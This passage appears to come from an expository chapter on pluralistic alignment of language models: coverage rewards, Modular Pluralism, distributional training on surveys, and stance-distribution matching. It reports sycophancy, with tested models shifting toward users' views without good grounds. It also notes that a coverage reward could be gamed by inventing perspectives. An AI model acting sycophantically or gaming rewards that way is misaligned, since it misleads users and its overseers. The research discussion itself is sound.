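*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that evidence for one form of pluralism isn't evidence for another. An Overton answer needs both coverage (the share of people's views that it includes) and validity (the share of its views that people hold). An answer with the three residents' views and one invented view has full coverage but a validity of 75%. If developers tell a steerable model to answer as a particular group would, its answers should not only change but move closer to what members of that group say in surveys. Testing a distributional model requires comparing the full set of answer frequencies with survey data, which will have its own sampling error.

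### Showing the range of views

Ordinary alignment training already pushes models somewhat towards Overton answers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that aligned models give longer responses that combine information from several of the base model's answers. This, along with the removal of poor answers, largely explained the apparent loss of diversity in answers to the open-ended questions it studied. A model's answers can therefore vary less from run to run without covering fewer views.

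Models still leave out many views, however. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 participants representative of the US population. On a coverage scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Taking a careful middle position doesn't solve the problem, as *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between these scores and political neutrality.

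#### Training for coverage

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) train a model to cover more views. Their data comes from ValuePrism, a collection of about 218,000 perspectives on social situations, which a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed repeated perspectives and added new ones until each situation had at least five. They first trained the model on 16,000 examples to list its perspectives before summarising them for the user. They then trained it with GRPO on 12,000 situations.

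The reward gives up to 1.5 for coverage, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. To measure coverage, a similarity model compares the listed perspectives with the stored ones. A pair counts only if each perspective is the other's best match and their similarity passes a threshold. Both then leave the pool, so, as in IntentRL, the model can't earn coverage twice for one view. On situations with five stored perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 with this matching rule and 39.4 without it.

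Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that remain after near-duplicates are merged. Training for coverage kept making the model's responses longer until uniqueness was included in the reward, which made their length level off. Giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the score from 54.6 to 43.7.

The table compares the trained models with other models explicitly instructed to give several views. The first score measures how well responses express the stored perspectives, on a scale from 0 to 100. The second measures coverage on an adapted version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues.

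| Model | Test from the same source as the training data | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training clearly helped Qwen3-8B on both tests, and the model no longer needed to be told to give several views. But both trained models beat GPT-5.4 only on the first test, and part of their advantage there probably comes from learning what ValuePrism's perspectives look like. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

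The reward checks coverage much better than validity. If a response matches all five stored perspectives and adds three invented ones that differ from each other and from the rest, coverage and uniqueness both stay at 100%, so the reward does not fall. A penalty for unmatched perspectives would discourage invention, but it would also discourage real views that the dataset lacks.

Automated scoring adds some uncertainty. Poole-Dayan's preprint of the benchmark paper (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between its automated scores and human judgements. That supports using the scores to compare models, but a judge could still miscount views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that language models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains.

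#### Combining several models

The last row of the table is a system from *Modular Pluralism* (2024), which gets its range of views from separate models. The original version fine-tuned six copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each of these community models comments on the user's question, and a larger main model then uses the comments in one of three ways. For an Overton answer, it summarises them all. For a steerable answer, it picks the comment closest to the requested view and responds on that basis. For a distributional answer, it produces one set of probabilities $d_i$ from each comment, and the system averages them:

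$$d = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ could be the shares of Democrats, Republicans and independents among registered US voters.

With an aligned main model, the Overton version covered 27.8% more values than the best alternative in one test and 50.3% more in another. Steering improved less, with the community models raising ChatGPT's accuracy at predicting a US group's most common survey answer from 53.1% to 56.4%.

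A developer can add a missing community without retraining the main model, which is useful when the main model belongs to another company, but every request then involves several models. Reweighting the communities cannot recover a view that is missing from all the models. With equal weights, a community's influence depends on how the developer divides the communities, so splitting one into two would double its influence without any change in public opinion.

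### Matching how often each view occurs

A direct way to match a population is to train on its survey results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B, on 1,506 US opinion questions. One was about what priority the government should give to increasing education spending. The answers were 53.8% "top priority", 34.0% "important", 8.2% "lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". Jo used the full set of shares as the training target, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would use a single answer.

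Jo measured the gap between the model's shares and the public's with the Wasserstein distance, which counts a shift to a neighbouring answer as a smaller error than a shift across the scale. The average distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on questions left out of training, close to the 0.12 on the training questions. Choosing one sampling temperature for all questions reduced the distance to only 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but requires knowing the survey results in advance.

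The improvement also carried over between topics. In a second experiment, Jo trained the model on one of eight topics at a time, and it moved closer to the public's views on nearly all the others. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from politics to trust in institutions.

Open answers were harder to match. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", each answered by 100 people. On unseen questions, training reduced the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal, from about 0.74 to 0.67, so most of the mismatch remained. Training also made the opinion model less accurate on a general knowledge test and the *Family Feud* model more accurate, but the *Family Feud* model cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines.

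A model can match people's choices well on average and still make serious errors. In a hypothetical case from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, one group chooses option A 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall 50/50 split. In another example from the paper, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten chose.

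#### Stance-distribution matching

Developers usually want a model to be helpful and accurate as well as balanced. In the paper that measured the loss of steerability, Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to raise the reward while controlling how often each view appears. They add a second penalty to the standard objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

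Here $p$ is the share of the policy's responses that express each view, and $q$ is the target the developer chooses. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the shares closer to the target.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the best policy changes only how often each view appears. Among the responses that express one view, it keeps the same relative probabilities as ordinary reinforcement learning, so it still favours the better-argued responses for every view. The share of view $s$ is a compromise between its share under ordinary reinforcement learning, $p_{\mathrm{RL}}$, and the target:

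$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RL}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\; q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)}$$

For the car-free streets question, suppose the starting model gives the three views equally often and the reward model scores a broad expansion 0.4 above the other two. With β = 0.1, the shares are:

| Training | Broad expansion | With exemptions | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
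| λ = 0.1 | 84.0% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| λ = 1 | 57.5% | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| λ = 10 | 50.8% | 29.5% | 19.7% |
| Target | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The second penalty also prevents collapse when the tie to the reference model is weak. As β approaches zero with λ = 1, the shares settle at about 60%, 24% and 16%, while ordinary training would give a broad expansion nearly every time. Because the penalty applies to views, a view doesn't get a larger share just because it can be worded in more ways, whereas it can under MARA, which equalises the probabilities of individual texts.

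The practical method, stance-distribution matching, departs from the theorem. Estimating the shares separately for every prompt would take too many samples, so a language model rates the stance of each response from 1 to 7, and training compares the pooled ratings from all relevant prompts with one target. A policy could meet a 50/50 target by always supporting car-free streets and always opposing a congestion charge, in which case someone who asks only about car-free streets would hear only one side. But Dierking and colleagues consider a pooled target more natural, since few users want a model to change its position each time they repeat a question.

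Two preliminary runs tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a balanced target for another. The share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 for attitudes to hierarchy and from 1.12 to 0.67 for individualism. The second target was harder to reach because many of its questions also involved the rewarded value, so the two goals conflicted. The runs show that a developer can raise reward and adjust the balance of views together, though neither run reached its target.

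### Following a stated view

A steerable model can give each user one useful answer, but it needs to know which view to follow. In an example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant suggests a recipe with animal products by default but should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. The user may say so in the request or have mentioned it earlier. Personalisation lets the model carry such information from one conversation to the next. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes personal memory stores as one way for users to gain some control over models they had little part in designing.

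Predicting what one person likes is different from representing a range of views, so personalisation doesn't make a system pluralistic. It can even reduce the range each person sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the models covered fewer views when they were told what the user believed.

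Population-level tests can miss sycophancy. Suppose residents are split 50/30/20 on car-free streets. If each resident states an opinion and the model agrees, its answers match the population's split, but no resident hears a different view. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that a model should therefore keep disagreement visible within each conversation by saying that its view is one of several, pointing out where the user's view conflicts with others, and changing its position for reasons rather than because the user insists. A small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o found that both often shifted towards the user's view without good grounds.

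Training a model to match a group's opinions can change other behaviour, such as sycophancy. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used the same amount of data and training for each of 13 groups, but the model's match with their opinions improved by different amounts. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased, so a single average hid the changes. The unequal gains don't prove that the method disadvantages any group, since some groups' opinions may be less consistent or further from the starting model's.

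### Objections to pluralistic targets

Someone has to choose whose views count. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population the target should represent for a general assistant with users around the world. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that opinions change over time and that existing inequalities shape them, so copying today's frequencies can reproduce past exclusion while appearing neutral. A common view can also be harmful, and a model trained to match the population would repeat it often. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers before matching the rest, but someone has to define "unreasonable". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends that developers state which population they used and whether they are describing its opinions or deliberately changing the balance, for example to give neglected arguments more room. This usefully opens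 the choice to criticism, but it doesn't tell developers what to choose. Dierking and colleagues set the targets by hand in their two runs, with half the weight on each side and none in the middle.

Overton answers also risk false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Sorensen and colleagues partly guard against this by limiting their definition to questions without an established correct answer, and by requiring a reasonable answer to have either some evidence or the support of a significant part of the population. But a popular falsehood could still qualify if the question is not first identified as settled. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest stating how much support each view has. That would help with car-free streets, where it is useful to know whether half or a fifth of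 residents hold a view. It helps less with factual claims because, as *The Table of Media Bias Elements* notes, a false claim can influence readers even when a fact-check accompanies it. It is safer to leave the claim out or explain plainly that it is false.

A model told to answer as a member of a group, such as a religion, may stereotype it by exaggerating how much it differs from others and ignoring disagreement within it. One remedy is to use people's recorded answers instead of what the model associates with the group's label. Another is to include questions on which groups mostly agree, since a faithful model should show little difference there. Narrower groups, such as older women of one religion in one region, avoid some crude generalisations but provide fewer people's answers to learn from. If a survey reached only 30 members of a group and half of them chose an answer, the 95% margin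 of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

### What carries over to ambiguous requests

An Overton answer resembles a list of readings, and its training reward is close to the one in IntentRL. But opinions and readings should be selected and presented differently. Opinion polls can help decide which views on car-free streets are reasonable, whereas a reading of the film request that only 3% of users intend is still correct for those users if the wording and context allow it. A paragraph can combine several opinions, but someone querying a database needs separate, labelled results to choose from. Running the queries also compares readings more reliably than a similarity model does.

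Matching the frequencies of different views works poorly for ambiguous instructions. Knowing that 60% of people want the budget to apply to both genres doesn't show what this user wants, and, as shown earlier, guessing in those proportions serves fewer people than always choosing the common reading. A target pooled across requests would be even less informative, because a model could apply the final phrase to both nouns in 60% of all requests and still choose the wrong 60%. The frequencies are useful for other decisions, such as which reading to list first and whether a wrong guess is likely enough to justify asking a question.

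Of these approaches, following the user applies best to ambiguous instructions. The user is the authority on what their request means, so accepting "I meant only the thrillers" is correct and not sycophantic, whereas a model that always agrees with the user on a contested question may hide good arguments. If someone has repeatedly corrected the model to apply a budget to every genre, that is good evidence of what they want in the next film search, though the model should still say which reading it used.
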